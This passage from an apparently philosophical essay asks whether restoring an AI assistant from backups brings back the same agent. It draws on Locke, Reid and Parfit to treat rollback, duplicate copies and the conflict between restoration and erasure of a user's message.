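### Whether the earlier agent has been restored

Replay produces the assistant that would have existed on day 30. That assistant never ran, so replay does not restore an earlier agent. A rollback to day 11 does reproduce an earlier state, and the provider can check this by comparing the restored files, model and standing instructions with the originals. This comparison is as strict as the one in the never-exposed standard, but it uses an agent that existed instead of a hypothetical twin.

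If the restored assistant matches the original, the two are qualitatively identical. It is harder to settle whether they are numerically identical, meaning one and the same assistant. Locke holds that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence. Reid agrees that once something has ceased to exist, nobody can produce that very thing again, only another like it. He uses this to object to Locke's account of persons, arguing that if a person consisted in consciousness, dreamless sleep would end that person for good.

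Parfit discusses a gold watch that lay in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. On one view the watch did not exist during that month, and on another it existed all along in its parts. A saved assistant resembles the watch in pieces, since its weights, instructions and memory files all survive while nothing is running. If this counts as continued existence, restoring the assistant does not give it a second beginning. The comparison fails if the provider has lost the files and Dana describes her old conversations to a new assistant, which would then have relearned them, as Roger did.

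Parfit's question about the right kind of cause is easier to answer for software than for people. His narrow criterion accepts only the normal cause of continuity, which in people includes the continued existence of the brain. His wide criterion accepts any reliable cause, so the traveller whose body the machine destroys could survive as his Replica. For Dana's assistant, the normal cause is software copying stored text into a model's context. Restoring a verified backup uses almost the same process, so the assistant could meet both criteria.

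Copies are a greater difficulty, because a provider can restore the day-11 state twice and run both assistants. Each quasi-remembers everything up to day 11 and has an equal claim to be the original, so under Parfit's criterion neither is identical to the day-11 assistant. An examiner could not detect a second copy from a restored assistant's files or answers, which would be the same without it. To support the numerical claim, the provider needs a record of every copy it has run.

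Accurate recall also doesn't prove that an assistant took part in a conversation. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* describes a test in which researchers swapped two agents' memories and conversation state at a saved point, then restarted the simulated world. The swapped state also governed how the agents behaved from then on.

Restoration can also conflict with erasure. Suppose that on day 40 Dana wants her assistant back exactly as it was on day 29. That state includes the day-12 message, the summary and the profile note, so restoring it would undo the erasure under all three standards. If the provider has made the message unrecoverable, it cannot restore the day-29 state. It can still restore the day-11 state, which never contained the message.
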